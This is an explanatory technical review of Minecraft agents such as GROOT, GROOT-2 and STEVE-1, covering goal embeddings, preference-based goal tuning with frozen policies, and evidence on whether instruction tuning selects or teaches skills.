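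Success was lower when Deng and colleagues retested GROOT on 12 tasks, most of them more than 100 times each. It averaged about 53 percent on the nine tasks for which they report success rates, with rates on individual tasks from 19 to 100 percent. When they retrained it on recordings cut at the boundaries their method detects, instead of every 128 frames, the average rose to 70 percent.

They also tested the method's two kinds of cut separately. The average score across all 12 tasks was 64.2 with fixed cuts, 87.4 with cuts at logged events, 91.8 with cuts based on VPT's errors, and 93.3 with both. Cuts based on VPT's errors alone therefore yielded almost the whole improvement. The better version of GROOT thus depends on a pretrained policy, which prepared its training data but didn't supply its weights.

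### Mining at a constant depth

In the diamond test, both agents started on the surface with a diamond pickaxe and night vision, and had ten minutes to find diamonds. The first reference video showed digging down, and once an agent passed a set depth, the software switched to a video of horizontal mining. GROOT found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts (16 percent), and STEVE-1 found none.

With only four successes, the difference could be chance. If the two agents were equally likely to succeed, GROOT would get all four about one time in 18. The agents' behavior underground is better evidence that they differ. In the example *GROOT* describes, GROOT stayed at the same height for a long time, while STEVE-1 soon sank to the unbreakable bedrock and got stuck. CraftJarvis tried several videos with STEVE-1, and none kept it at the same height.

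A 0.8-second clip of a pickaxe hitting stone looks much the same whether the player is tunneling forward or downward, so STEVE-1's goal may not have specified the direction. MineDreamer found diamonds using the same policy with updated goals, which supports this explanation.

### Goals that hold less

CraftJarvis trained a version of GROOT without the KL term to see what the term's limit on the goal contributes. The full agent collected twice as much seagrass and 1.5 times as much wood but was no better at using a bow, though each result comes from only ten episodes. The team suggests that finding trees or diving for seagrass requires adapting the demonstration to new terrain, whereas a player can draw and fire a bow anywhere.

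The team also tried three condition slots instead of one, which gives the goal more room:

| Task | One slot | Three slots |
|---|---|---|
| Distance explored | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Height of pillar | 37.6 | 13.3 |
| Grass collected | 23.8 | 5.6 |
| Seagrass collected | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Dirt collected | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Stone mined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

Performance fell sharply on three tasks and changed little on the others. A larger goal can describe the reference video in more detail, but much of that detail may apply only to the place where the video was recorded. Both experiments suggest that GROOT follows a video better when it cannot store every detail.

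### Why GROOT needs less guidance

GROOT sometimes wandered off during tasks such as making obsidian. To correct this, CraftJarvis adapted STEVE-1's guidance formula. GROOT's version subtracts the action scores that the policy gives for a second reference video, in which a player travels around freely, whereas STEVE-1 subtracts the scores that its policy gives without a goal. Guidance improved GROOT's success at making obsidian, building snow golems, enchanting swords, and digging three down and filling one up. GROOT worked best with a guidance strength $\lambda$ of about 1.5, compared with about 6.5 for STEVE-1.

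*GROOT* suggests a possible reason for this gap. VPT learned from players with many different goals but never received those goals as input, so it may have learned "overly smooth" action probabilities that blend them all. STEVE-1 started from VPT, so it might need strong guidance to produce behavior specific to one goal. GROOT had a goal in every training example, so its behavior may already differ more between goals.

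The two values of $\lambda$ are hard to compare, though, because the agents subtract different scores. A hypothetical agent might attack with probability 60 percent when told to chop a tree, 40 percent without a goal, and 5 percent when told to travel. Guidance multiplies the difference in log-odds by $\lambda$, and that difference is 0.81 between chopping and no goal but 3.35 between chopping and traveling. Subtracting the no-goal scores with $\lambda = 6.5$ then has the same effect as subtracting the traveling scores with $\lambda \approx 1.6$.

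The choice of what to subtract could therefore explain the whole gap, even if pretraining had no influence. A fair test of the conjecture would be to train the same network twice, once from VPT's weights and once from random weights, and use the same form of guidance for both.

### When the video is ambiguous

According to the CraftJarvis team, GROOT's main weakness is its sensitivity to the choice of reference video. Two videos that a person would consider equivalent can produce different behavior. The team attributes this to training without labels. A video of someone chopping an oak could mean "get wood", "attack what is in front of you" or "walk forward and then stop", and the training loss doesn't favor the meaning a person has in mind. The team suggests fine-tuning on labeled examples or using human preferences to align the goals.

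An early experiment with text instructions gave modest results. The team replaced the video encoder with BERT, a pretrained language network, and trained BERT on clips labeled from the game's event log while keeping the policy frozen. In 30-second episodes, the grass the agent collected on request rose from 3.9 to 17.3 and the wood from 0.4 to 3.7. Seagrass collection did not improve, perhaps because the data held only about 300 examples. *GROOT* calls the experiment very preliminary and says text still controls the agent only weakly.

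Cai and colleagues explain the ambiguity more precisely, and their argument applies to the tree example. With $\beta = 1$, a goal that marks the player's choice adds 0.69 to the KL term and nothing to the cloning term, while an empty goal does the opposite. The totals are equal, so the loss doesn't determine how much the goal should contain. Changing $\beta$ favors fuller or emptier goals, but it cannot teach the network which details matter to people.

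At one extreme, called posterior collapse, the goal carries no information and the policy ignores it. At the other, called mechanical imitation, the goal encodes the demonstrator's exact movements. If a reference video shows a player walking forward underground and mining a diamond, an agent that copies the movements might walk into lava that wasn't in the video, while one that understood the purpose would go around it.

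### GROOT-2 adds labels

GROOT-2 trains on a mixture of labeled and unlabeled recordings. Unlabeled clips go through much the same procedure as in GROOT. For a labeled clip, the encoder $e$ also turns the label $w$ into a distribution over goal embeddings, and training adds a second loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lab}} = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim e(g \mid w)}\Big[\sum_t -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_{1:t}, g) - \beta_2 \log e(g \mid s_{1:T})\Big].$$

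The first part trains the policy to reproduce the player's actions from the label's goal. The second raises the probability that the video's distribution gives to that goal, adjusting only the video side. A clip of someone hunting a cow then has to produce a goal similar to the one for the phrase "hunt a cow", even if the player's path and keypresses were unusual.

The labeled set covered about 35 percent of the Minecraft data, though Cai and colleagues call it relatively small. It had 414,387 clips, about 200 times as many as the 2,000 that people labeled for STEVE-1. The labels took little effort to produce, however, because they came from the game's log of events such as breaking a block or killing an animal. ChatGPT wrote a description for each type of event, and the software attached it to the 128 frames around each event.

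The researchers extended SkillForge to 100 tasks and ran each one 30 times. The table gives success rates in percent, and its last row is an average weighted by the number of tasks:

| Task group (number of tasks) | VPT | STEVE-1, video | GROOT, video | GROOT-2, video | GROOT-2, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat (16) | 11 | 15 | 18 | 37 | 40 |
| Hunting (10) | 20 | 10 | 28 | 48 | 43 |
| Riding (4) | 7 | 38 | 26 | 51 | 46 |
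| Breeding (8) | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 | 22 |
| Crafting (20) | 4 | 6 | 15 | 27 | 18 |
| Mining (20) | 7 | 10 | 22 | 36 | 37 |
| Interacting (10) | 21 | 40 | 57 | 63 | 55 |
| Planting (12) | 22 | 43 | 75 | 77 | 75 |
| All tasks (100) | 11 | 18 | 30 | 43 | 40 |

With video goals, GROOT-2 improved on GROOT by the most percentage points in riding, hunting and combat, and by hardly any in planting. When hunting, GROOT tended to repeat the attack action, whereas GROOT-2 followed the animal, as one would expect if the labels had made the goal represent the purpose of a movement rather than the movement itself. STEVE-1 with text did best at riding, with 54 percent.

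The improvement may not come entirely from the labels, because GROOT-2 also has a different image network, which started from CLIP's weights, and combines the goal with each frame in a new way. Language Table, a simulation in which a robot arm pushes colored blocks around a board, provides a cleaner test. When given reference videos, GROOT-2 succeeded 76 percent of the time, but only 10 percent without the labeled loss. The labels prevented the mechanical imitation seen in the version without that loss, which copied the arm's path in the video and ignored the blocks' colors and shapes.

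### More labels or more play

Cai and colleagues trained the agent with none, a quarter, half or all of their unlabeled Minecraft gameplay. They tested it on chopping trees, hunting, fighting, opening chests and climbing mountains, and scored it relative to skilled players. Performance improved steadily as they added gameplay. The labeled data had no text instructions for opening chests or climbing mountains, so the improvement on those tasks shows that an agent can learn to follow videos of activities without text instructions for them.

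The researchers varied the share of labeled data only in Language Table, where they kept the total number of recordings constant. Success with text instructions rose from 10 percent with no labels to 65 percent with a quarter of the data labeled, 82 percent with half and 83 percent with four-fifths. Most of the gain therefore came from labeling the first quarter, and the researchers suggest that labeling half the data may be the best compromise between performance and cost.

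Half is still a large share, and the dataset reportedly contains 100 million recordings. The curve also comes from a simple tabletop world with five kinds of task, so it doesn't show how few labels GROOT-2 would need in Minecraft. GROOT-2 probably needs more than STEVE-1's 2,000 because, without MineCLIP, it has to learn much of how words relate to play from its own labels.

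## Tuning only the goal while the policy stays frozen

A goal-following agent can fail a task because it lacks the skill or because the prompt is poor. STEVE-1 collected almost three times as much dirt when prompted with a list of synonyms instead of "get dirt", and GROOT can behave differently when given two reference videos that look equivalent to a person. A test with one prompt per task therefore measures the prompt as well as the policy.

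*Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy frozen and searches for a better goal by adjusting the 512 numbers in the goal vector, based on comparisons between the agent's better and worse attempts. Because the network doesn't change, any improvement is unusually direct evidence of what the policy could already do.

### Searching for a better goal

Users can only choose among the goals that some sentence or video happens to produce, and they can't easily tell which of these will work. As the lay summary of *Preference Goal Tuning* points out, a prompt that looks clear to a person may still lead to the wrong actions. The same problem occurs in robotics, where *VLA Grounder* (2026) reports that policies are highly sensitive to how a user expresses a goal. A vector is easier to improve than a sentence because an optimizer can change each number slightly and calculate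 how the change affects the probability of every action. The procedure works as follows:

1. Convert a prompt, such as a reference video, into a goal vector in the usual way.
2. Have the frozen policy attempt the task many times with this goal, and record the frames, the actions and the reward from the game.
3. Rank the attempts by reward or by human judgment, and pair better attempts with worse ones.
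4. Adjust the goal vector by gradient descent so that the actions in the better attempts become more likely relative to those in the worse ones.
5. Play with the new goal, and repeat the process with fresh attempts if further improvement seems possible.

The training script that Zhao and colleagues published sets some pairs aside and keeps the version of the goal with the lowest loss on them. This reduces the risk of fitting the goal to chance details of a few attempts.

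The project's summary mentions about 100 attempts, but the detailed settings list 180 preferred and 180 rejected attempts for each Minecraft task. In the code's example for collecting wood, each attempt ends after 128 steps, or 6.4 seconds. At that length, 360 attempts add up to 38 minutes of play, all by the agent. That is far less than STEVE-1's 750 hours, but it covers only one task, and someone has to supply a reward or a judgment for each attempt.

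### The preference loss

The loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for tuning language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose one. DPO then changes the model's weights so that the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, using a copy of the original model as the reference. In goal tuning, a recorded attempt replaces the answer and actions replace words. Each attempt $\tau$ gets a score for how much more likely its actions are under the new goal than under the starting one:

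$$D_g(\tau) = \sum_t \big[\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g_{\text{ref}})\big].$$

The loss then compares the score of a preferred attempt $\tau^w$ with that of a rejected attempt $\tau^l$:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[D_g(\tau^w) - D_g(\tau^l)]\big)\Big].$$

Here $g$ is the goal being tuned and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting goal. $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g)$ is the probability that the frozen policy assigns to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ is over the pairs of attempts. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the new behavior close to the old. The team used 0.6 in Minecraft.

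At the start, $g$ equals $g_{\text{ref}}$, so every score is 0 and the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.69. Suppose a new goal makes each of the 128 actions in the preferred attempt 1 percent more likely, in relative terms, and each action in the rejected attempt 1 percent less likely. The two scores then differ by about 2.56, and the loss falls to 0.19. Tiny changes at each step can thus add up to a large difference over a whole attempt, much as they do with guidance in STEVE-1.

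DPO for language models updates the weights, whereas goal tuning updates only the prompt's vector. Neither needs a separate reward model. Goal tuning also needs no model of the game, because Minecraft responds to a given action in the same way under the original and tuned goals, and its responses cancel out of the scores.

Zhao and colleagues derive the loss from a tradeoff between doing the task well and staying close to the original behavior:

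$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\tau \mid g)\,\|\,\pi(\tau \mid g_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

where $r(\tau)$ measures how well an attempt performs the task. If some goal vector could produce any mixture of attempts, the best one, $g^*$, would satisfy

$$\pi(\tau \mid g^*) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(\tau \mid g_{\text{ref}})\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ making the probabilities add up to 1. DPO assumes that the chance of someone preferring one attempt over another depends on the difference between their values of $r$. Under that assumption, $r$ drops out of the calculation and only the loss above remains.

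The ideal solution reweights what the agent already did. In a hypothetical task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\beta = 0.6$ gives each success 5.3 times the weight of a failure. This would raise a 40 percent success rate to 78 percent and a 0.5 percent rate to 2.6 percent, but an agent that never succeeded would stay at zero. Real results can differ because 512 numbers cannot produce every possible mixture of attempts. The same ideal also applies when DPO changes all of a policy's weights, so the argument for selection has to rest on the frozen weights, not on the formula alone.

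### Gains over ordinary prompts

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to GROOT and STEVE-1 on 17 tasks, drawn mainly from SkillForge. They left out tasks that the agents already completed every time and tasks, such as building, for which the game provides no automatic reward. They added obsidian mining because the agent must pursue one goal for a long time. Each task had three starting scenes. They ran 1,000 test episodes with the original goals and 500 with the tuned ones, far more than the ten per task in many earlier Minecraft experiments.

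In the scenes used for tuning, the relative gain per task averaged 72.0 percent for GROOT and 81.6 percent for STEVE-1. On the six GROOT tasks with detailed results available, gains range from 15 to 44 percent and average 29 percent. Performance on the remaining tasks must therefore have nearly doubled on average to bring the overall figure to 72 percent.

The improvement does not depend on starting from a bad prompt. For collecting wood, the team tuned five different prompts over several rounds, and all five ended up outperforming the best hand-picked reference video. The people choosing videos had evidently missed goals that the same network could use to collect more wood.

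The method can also learn from human judgments. People ranked GROOT's attempts at climbing a hill, and the team tuned the goal on 40 preferred and 40 rejected attempts. GROOT's skill rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0, but each value has an uncertainty of about 0.9, so the size of the benefit is unclear from this smaller experiment.

### Changing the goal or changing the weights

The team compared goal tuning with full fine-tuning, which used preferences to adjust all of GROOT's roughly 86 million trainable weights. They tested both methods in the original scenes (in-distribution) and in changed ones (out-of-distribution). The changed scenes kept the task but altered the world, landscape, tools or an object's position. For example, the agent might hunt with a diamond axe instead of an iron sword.

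The wood and mining rows show average rewards, and the other rows show success rates in percent. Scores from the two kinds of scene are not directly comparable, because changing the scene can make a task easier or harder.

| Task | Original goal | Full fine-tuning | Tuned goal | Original goal, changed scenes | Full fine-tuning, changed scenes | Tuned goal, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
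| Collect wood | 3.14 | 3.46 | 3.62 | 3.88 | 4.04 | 4.22 |
| Craft with a stonecutter | 31.0 | 62.2 | 44.6 | 20.0 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Explore by mining | 4.91 | 6.00 | 6.58 | 3.90 | 4.77 | 5.38 |
| Hunt | 31.2 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| Use a tool on a pumpkin | 48.3 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 16.6 | 22.2 | 25.8 |
| Collect obsidian | 42.0 | 62.2 | 57.2 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

In the original scenes, the tuned goal roughly matched full fine-tuning on most tasks but did much worse on the stonecutter. In the changed scenes, it beat full fine-tuning on all six tasks. Zhao and colleagues report an average advantage of 13.4 percent in the changed scenes, while the rounded scores in the table give about 14 percent.

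That advantage is probably real, but it may be small. If the methods were equally good, a lead on all six tasks would occur only about once in 64 tries. However, each of the four differences in success rate could be chance on its own, if full fine-tuning also had 500 test episodes per task.

Language models show a similar pattern. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, a 2021 paper on tuning the vectors that precede a model's input, reports that tuning these vectors tends to work better than tuning the model itself when the test questions come from a very different domain than the training data. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, so it can learn details that appear only in the training examples more easily than tuning a goal vector can.

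The researchers also tried three methods that adjust fewer weights: LoRA (393,000 parameters), BitFit (80,000) and VeRA (15,000). In the changed scenes, goal tuning beat all three on four of the six tasks. However, it was the worst of the four methods at hunting, and LoRA did better at collecting obsidian (10.6 percent versus 8.2), so training fewer parameters does not always improve generalization.

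### Learning tasks one after another

Tuning a network on a series of tasks can damage what it learned earlier, because updates for a new task overwrite weights that an old one needs. Goal tuning avoids this by storing a separate vector for each task. Loading the obsidian vector restores exactly the policy tuned for obsidian, no matter how many other goals the team has tuned since.

Zhao and colleagues trained on obsidian, the pumpkin task, making a crafting table and climbing, in that order. They compared goal tuning with sequential fine-tuning and with three methods meant to prevent forgetting: replaying old examples, penalizing changes to important weights, and keeping the new model's outputs close to the old one's. All four alternatives changed the whole policy. In familiar scenes, the alternatives beat goal tuning on obsidian and the pumpkin, but goal tuning produced a crafting table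 in 14.6 percent of attempts, compared with at most 8.6 percent for the alternatives. In changed scenes, goal tuning did best on all three tasks that the team scored.

Forgetting explains little of this difference. Under plain sequential fine-tuning, the success rate on the obsidian task in the changed scenes was 6.0 percent right after training on it and 6.8 percent after training on the other three tasks. The pumpkin score fell only from 23.6 to 20.4. These four tasks barely tested forgetting, though, and a longer series might cause more of it.

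The crafting-table task is better evidence of what the policy could already do. In changed scenes, GROOT crafted a table in 6.0 percent of attempts with its original goal and 18.4 percent with the tuned goal. Plain fine-tuning of the weights reached only 5.2 percent directly after training on the task. Searching for a better goal input therefore tripled the success rate of a network that had never practiced crafting in those scenes.

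### Longer tasks and robot arms

An earlier version of the paper tested tuned goals under JARVIS-1's planner. GROOT started in a forest, facing a random direction, and had 1,000 steps to help make one of five wooden items, including a sword, a boat and a large chest. Average success rose from about 75 to 87 percent. JARVIS-1 provides a script for crafting, so much of this gain may come from gathering wood more reliably. The researchers suggest that tuned goals could link planners to policies, but the long tasks they had tried were all fairly simple.

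Zhao and colleagues also applied the method to OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. They tuned only the vectors that represent the words of the instruction. They tested it on LIBERO-goal, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and in their settings they list only ten preferred and ten rejected attempts per task.

According to the project's summary, goal tuning performed better and needed less data than VLA-RL, which uses a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It also matched the preference method in Zhang and colleagues' *GRAPE*, which divides a task into stages and uses a large vision-language model to propose points in the scene for judging each stage. Goal tuning used a much simpler ranking. On one task, OpenVLA failed so often that the team raised $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.5 to keep training stable. The researchers warn that collecting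 enough attempts on real robots could be expensive or damage the equipment.

### What frozen weights prove

A policy's weights determine how it responds to every combination of frames and goal. Goal tuning changes only the goal input and leaves the weights fixed, so it can only select behavior the policy could already produce. When goal tuning raises GROOT's success at obsidian from 42.0 to 57.2 percent, the gain cannot come from a new skill stored in the weights. STEVE-1's tuning changed every weight in VPT, so its skills could have come from either pretraining or tuning.

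A sufficiently unusual vector might make a network do something new. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, a 2025 study of sequence predictors, found that tuned input vectors can push a network into internal states it never reaches with normal input, and can steer even untrained networks. However, a network that had learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias could not be steered to make the best possible predictions for a mixture of just two coins. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) informally states that, for tuning to succeed, the new task must be close enough to the pretraining tasks that the weights already contain the necessary mechanisms.

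Standard goal tuning largely avoids this objection because the frozen policy itself produces every preferred attempt, usually under an ordinary prompt. Tuning only makes behavior the agent has already shown more frequent. *VLA Grounder* also keeps its robot policy frozen, but it trains a separate model to rewrite the user's instruction as a more effective command. Since the policy still receives language, an improvement is harder to dismiss as the effect of a strange vector.

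### Where goal tuning reaches its limits

The procedure needs some successful attempts to use as preferred examples, but GROOT never completed a task with a trident when prompted with standard gameplay videos. In the earlier version of the paper, the researchers recorded 20 human demonstrations and used behavior cloning to tune only the goal. GROOT then succeeded, though still rarely. They concluded that it had the ability all along and lacked a suitable prompt. This is an example of a behavior that ordinary prompts failed to reveal, but the objection about unusual vectors is also strongest here, because the examples came from people rather than the policy.

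When tuning the goal with one preference loss fails, another loss may still find a better goal. In the changed scenes, DPO barely improved hunting, from 20.8 to 21.6 percent, but IPO found a goal vector that reached 32.8 percent with the policy still frozen. Training all the weights on six tasks together reached 31.4 percent, so DPO's small gain doesn't mean that hunting there required new learning. A third loss, SLiC-HF, made obsidian mining worse in the original scenes, lowering success from 42.0 to 34.4 percent. The result therefore depends on the search method as well as on the policy.

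The stonecutter task is the best candidate for a real limit on goal tuning. In the original scenes, goals tuned with the three losses succeeded in 37.0 to 44.6 percent of attempts, while full fine-tuning reached 62.2 percent. Changing the weights seems to have added something that no goal vector in these searches could bring out. That advantage disappeared in the changed scenes, where full fine-tuning succeeded slightly less often than the tuned goal. During full fine-tuning, the policy may have acquired new actions that worked only in the three training scenes, such as movements suited to one position of the stonecutter.

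None of the 17 tasks involved building, which includes some of the hardest behavior for Minecraft agents. The policies had also already learned to follow goals before their weights were frozen. GROOT learned its skills and goals together from contractor play, and STEVE-1 had trained on 540 hours of contractor play. Abilities that goal tuning reveals in STEVE-1 may therefore not have been present in VPT. A direct test would rebuild STEVE-1 with VPT's own weights frozen and train only the small layer that adds the goal.

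## Evidence from Minecraft on whether tuning selects or teaches

Goal tuning revealed abilities that ordinary prompts had not, but it did not show whether STEVE-1's skills came from VPT or from the instruction tuning. Lifshitz and colleagues hypothesize that most of the skills came from VPT. They note that STEVE-1 performs well even though instruction tuning used only about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining.

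The 1 percent figure is weak evidence by itself, because a small amount of training can teach a network new behavior. When OpenAI continued VPT's training on about 420 hours of contractors building houses, equal to 0.6 percent of its pretraining footage, the model started making tools it had never made. A better test is to compare the policy's behavior before and after tuning, and to try the same tuning on networks with different starting weights.

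### How VPT changed under its own fine-tuning

Baker and colleagues continued behavior cloning on two datasets, neither of which involved instructions, and compared the results with the foundation model:

| Measure | Tuned on early-game web video | Tuned on contractors building houses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | 4.3× | 7× |
| Planks | 6.1× | 59× |
| Crafting tables | 2.5× | 213× |
| All crafting | 5.5× | 59× |
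| New behaviors | None seen | Wooden tools, cobblestone, stone tools |

The early-game videos were already part of VPT's pretraining footage, and tuning on them selected existing behaviors by making them more frequent. Tuning on the house-building recordings, which were new to the network, seems to have taught it something, because it added tool crafting.

The house recordings also differed from the other dataset in having true keypresses instead of inferred ones, and their images may have looked more like those in the tests. If VPT already had some toolmaking ability that it couldn't use on unfamiliar images, training on the house recordings may partly have uncovered that ability.

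Pretraining affected how well the model performed after tuning on the house recordings. The foundation model's item counts in free play stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, but versions saved later still performed better after this tuning. Pretraining was therefore adding something that the item counts did not measure.

Baker and colleagues also pretrained networks on between 1 and 70,000 hours of play, then tuned each on the same house-building demonstrations. Only the network with the most pretraining learned to make stone tools. It was about seven times larger than the others, so the extra data may not explain the whole difference. The demonstrations showed how to make the tools, but whether a network could learn this from so few examples depended on its pretraining, its size, or both.

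VPT got much further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agent for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe over about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes. The agent that started from the foundation model learned every step up to mining iron ore and making furnaces but never learned to smelt iron. The agent that started from the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. Human players with the same goal achieved these in 57, 15 and 12 percent of episodes, respectively.

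Reinforcement learning can only reward what an agent happens to do. Baker and colleagues suspect that the foundation model almost never smelted iron, even when it had the materials. The early-game tuning had produced no visible new behavior, yet it allowed the agent to learn smelting later. It probably made some very rare actions common enough to earn a reward, which would be selection at rates too low to show up in item counts. But the complete diamond routine takes thousands of actions, and neither starting model ever performed it. An agent can therefore learn a long routine even if it already performed many of its steps occasionally.

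To preserve rare skills during this training, Baker and colleagues penalized the agent for moving too far from the pretrained policy. Without the penalty, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, when the agent could obtain logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. They think the agent forgot how to craft a wooden pickaxe while it was still learning to collect wood, before it had received any reward for making a pickaxe. This explanation assumes that the pretrained policy had some ability to make a pickaxe, although it did not make one in free play.

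*GROOT* reports that the diamond-trained model lost most of its other abilities even with the penalty. In the paper's human comparisons, it received a skill rating of 19.2, below the foundation model's 20.7 and the early-game model's 22.2. Each rating has an uncertainty of 0.8 or 0.9, so only the gap to the early-game model is reasonably clear. It is also hard to tell whether the model had forgotten its other skills or never chose to use them.

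### The model that STEVE-1 started from

Judging what instruction tuning added requires knowing which VPT model STEVE-1 started from, and two papers disagree on this. *GROOT* says it was the early-game model, while *MineDreamer* says it was the reinforcement-learning model.

The STEVE-1 paper doesn't name the starting weights of the final agent, but its results favor the second account. Lifshitz and colleagues compared several starting points and found that a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the foundation model generally performed best. They probably used that model for their main agent, and their released training script should confirm this. *GROOT*'s account may come from STEVE-1's main evaluation, which used an early-game model as the untuned baseline.

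Zhou and colleagues' description is probably also inexact. They describe a model that got diamonds after reinforcement learning from a behavior-cloned model, but the best starting point in Lifshitz and colleagues' comparison skipped that intermediate cloning stage. Judging by its name, it is the model that Baker and colleagues found could mine iron ore and make furnaces but not smelt iron.

If STEVE-1 started from this model, its base policy already made wooden and stone pickaxes, so instruction tuning did not have to teach this skill. The published comparisons with untuned VPT, including the 75-fold increase in dirt collected, would then compare STEVE-1 with a different model from the one that Lifshitz and colleagues tuned. They would still show that STEVE-1 follows instructions, but not how much tuning changed its base policy.

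### STEVE-1's skills in untuned VPT

Lifshitz and colleagues list tasks that STEVE-1 can do and the conditions each one requires. For many of these tasks, the table compares STEVE-1 with the foundation model in free play and with the reinforcement-learning models. The "seldom" entries in the last column are based on *GROOT*'s observations of the diamond-trained model, which may differ somewhat from STEVE-1's probable starting point.

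| STEVE-1 on request | What it needs first | Foundation model | Reinforcement-learning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chop trees | Nothing | Yes | Yes, almost immediately |
| Dig for dirt | Nothing | Yes | Yes, on the way to ore |
| Swim | Nothing | Yes | Seldom |
| Break flowers | Flowers nearby | Yes | Seldom |
| Hit animals | An animal close by and in view | Yes | Seldom |
| Build a tower | Blocks in the hotbar | Yes, by pillar jumping | Unknown |
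| Craft planks | Logs | Yes | Yes |
| Craft a table | Planks | Yes, 0.19 per hour | Yes |
| Collect cobblestone | A pickaxe in the hotbar | No | Yes |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | Materials and a placed table in view | No | Yes |

Compared with the foundation model, only the last two skills are candidates for acquisition. The foundation model had no opportunity to collect cobblestone because it never made a pickaxe, so crafting the pickaxe is the one clear gap. (The smallest pretrained VPT model did make a few wooden tools.)

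If STEVE-1 started from a model trained with reinforcement learning, its toolmaking no longer needs an explanation, but its swimming, breaking flowers and hitting animals still do. The base policy may have kept these skills from pretraining without using them, in which case instruction tuning selected them. If reinforcement learning erased them, instruction tuning must have taught them again.

The table is strong evidence that VPT's earlier training could have supplied these skills, since each had already appeared in at least one VPT model. It is weaker evidence that instruction tuning only selected them, because the skills are spread across different VPT models and STEVE-1 started from just one.

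### Tuning from four starting points

Lifshitz and colleagues tested the role of pretraining by applying the same tuning to a foundation model, an early-game model, a reinforcement-learning model and a network with random weights. Each run used 100 million frames, nearly two passes through the 54 million frames of gameplay. They then gave the agents video goals and measured the distance they traveled and the wood, dirt and seeds they collected.

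The agent that started from random weights collected dirt fairly well but, unlike all three pretrained agents, could not find and chop down trees. The tuning data were the same, so the difference must come from the starting weights. This is good evidence that STEVE-1's ability to collect wood depends on VPT's earlier training.

The dirt result instead suggests that tuning teaches. An agent trained only on the tuning data, without VPT pretraining, learned to dig. STEVE-1's largest advantage over untuned VPT is therefore in the skill that seems to need pretraining least.

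The experiment also can't show what pretraining contributed to chopping. A network that had only learned to recognize trees and hold down the attack button would have had a large advantage over random weights, even if it had never felled a tree. VPT's free play provides the missing evidence, because the foundation model chops trees without instructions. Together, the two findings are strong evidence that tuning mostly selected STEVE-1's tree chopping rather than taught it.

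GROOT learned to chop trees from random policy weights, so chopping doesn't require a pretrained policy. It trained on nearly four times as much contractor play as the agent that failed from random weights in Lifshitz and colleagues' experiment, and its network also received its own previous action as input. The agent that failed might have learned with more data, longer training or a different design.

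The reinforcement-learning model had trained for roughly 200,000 hours of game time before instruction tuning began. Lifshitz and colleagues attribute its good results to this amount of training. If they are right, some of STEVE-1's ability comes from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating video. That would still support the view that its skills predate instruction tuning.

This model was also the best starting point overall, which is more surprising because its behavior had become so narrow. If reinforcement learning had erased most other skills and tuning could only select among existing ones, the resulting agent should have done worse than the others on tasks outside the diamond routine, such as collecting seeds. Its good results suggest that those skills survived unused or that tuning could reteach them fairly quickly. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

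### Why wood and dirt improved late

Lifshitz and colleagues also measured how performance changed with the amount of tuning. Seed collection and distance traveled improved little after 20 million frames. Wood and dirt collection stayed roughly level until about 60 million frames and then rose rapidly. Success at chained tasks increased steadily, and crafting planks in particular became much more reliable.

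They describe these results as scaling with more data, but the dataset has only 54 million frames. The rapid rise in wood and dirt collected therefore began after about one full pass through the dataset, when the policy was training on repeated recordings.

A sudden rise can occur whether tuning teaches a new skill or selects an existing one. If the probability of attacking rises gradually from 95 to 99 percent per step, the chance of completing the 60 attacks needed to break a log jumps from about 5 to 55 percent. This explanation works less well for dirt, which breaks faster than wood.

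Guidance can make the rise steeper still. Suppose the policy attacks with probability 5 percent when it has no goal. The table shows the result of guidance with $\lambda = 7$, the value used for video goals in the main evaluation, if attacking has only one alternative:

| Probability of attacking with the goal | Probability after guidance |
|---|---|
| 6% | 20% |
| 7% | 48% |
| 10% | 95% |

If the scaling tests used similar guidance, a policy that gradually learns to use its goal input could appear to gain an ability suddenly.

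VPT had never received goals before tuning, so it may have been slow to learn what the 512 numbers in the goal input meant. However, STEVE-1 ended up collecting 22 times as many seeds as untuned VPT, and seed collection had stopped improving much by 20 million frames. Unless seed collection was already high at the start of tuning, the policy must have learned to use at least some goals by then. A general inability to read goals therefore can't explain why wood and dirt collection improved so much after that. The policy may have learned the meaning of some goals before others, or it may have been improving the skills themselves.

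For wood, tuning more likely selected an existing skill than taught a new one, because every plausible starting model already chopped trees. For dirt, both are possible, since an agent without pretraining learned to dig within 100 million frames.

The scaling tests also compared relevant goals, such as a clip of breaking wood when researchers measured logs collected, with irrelevant ones. Lifshitz and colleagues report that performance scaled differently for the two. If training had only made the agent chop more trees all the time, wood collection would have risen in the same way whatever the goal.

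The tuned policy had thus learned when to do things, but it may also have learned to do them better. An improvement that appears only on request would produce the same difference between relevant and irrelevant goals. Testing for such an improvement would require comparing STEVE-1's results with the best episodes of its base policy, because the base policy's average includes episodes in which it was doing something else.

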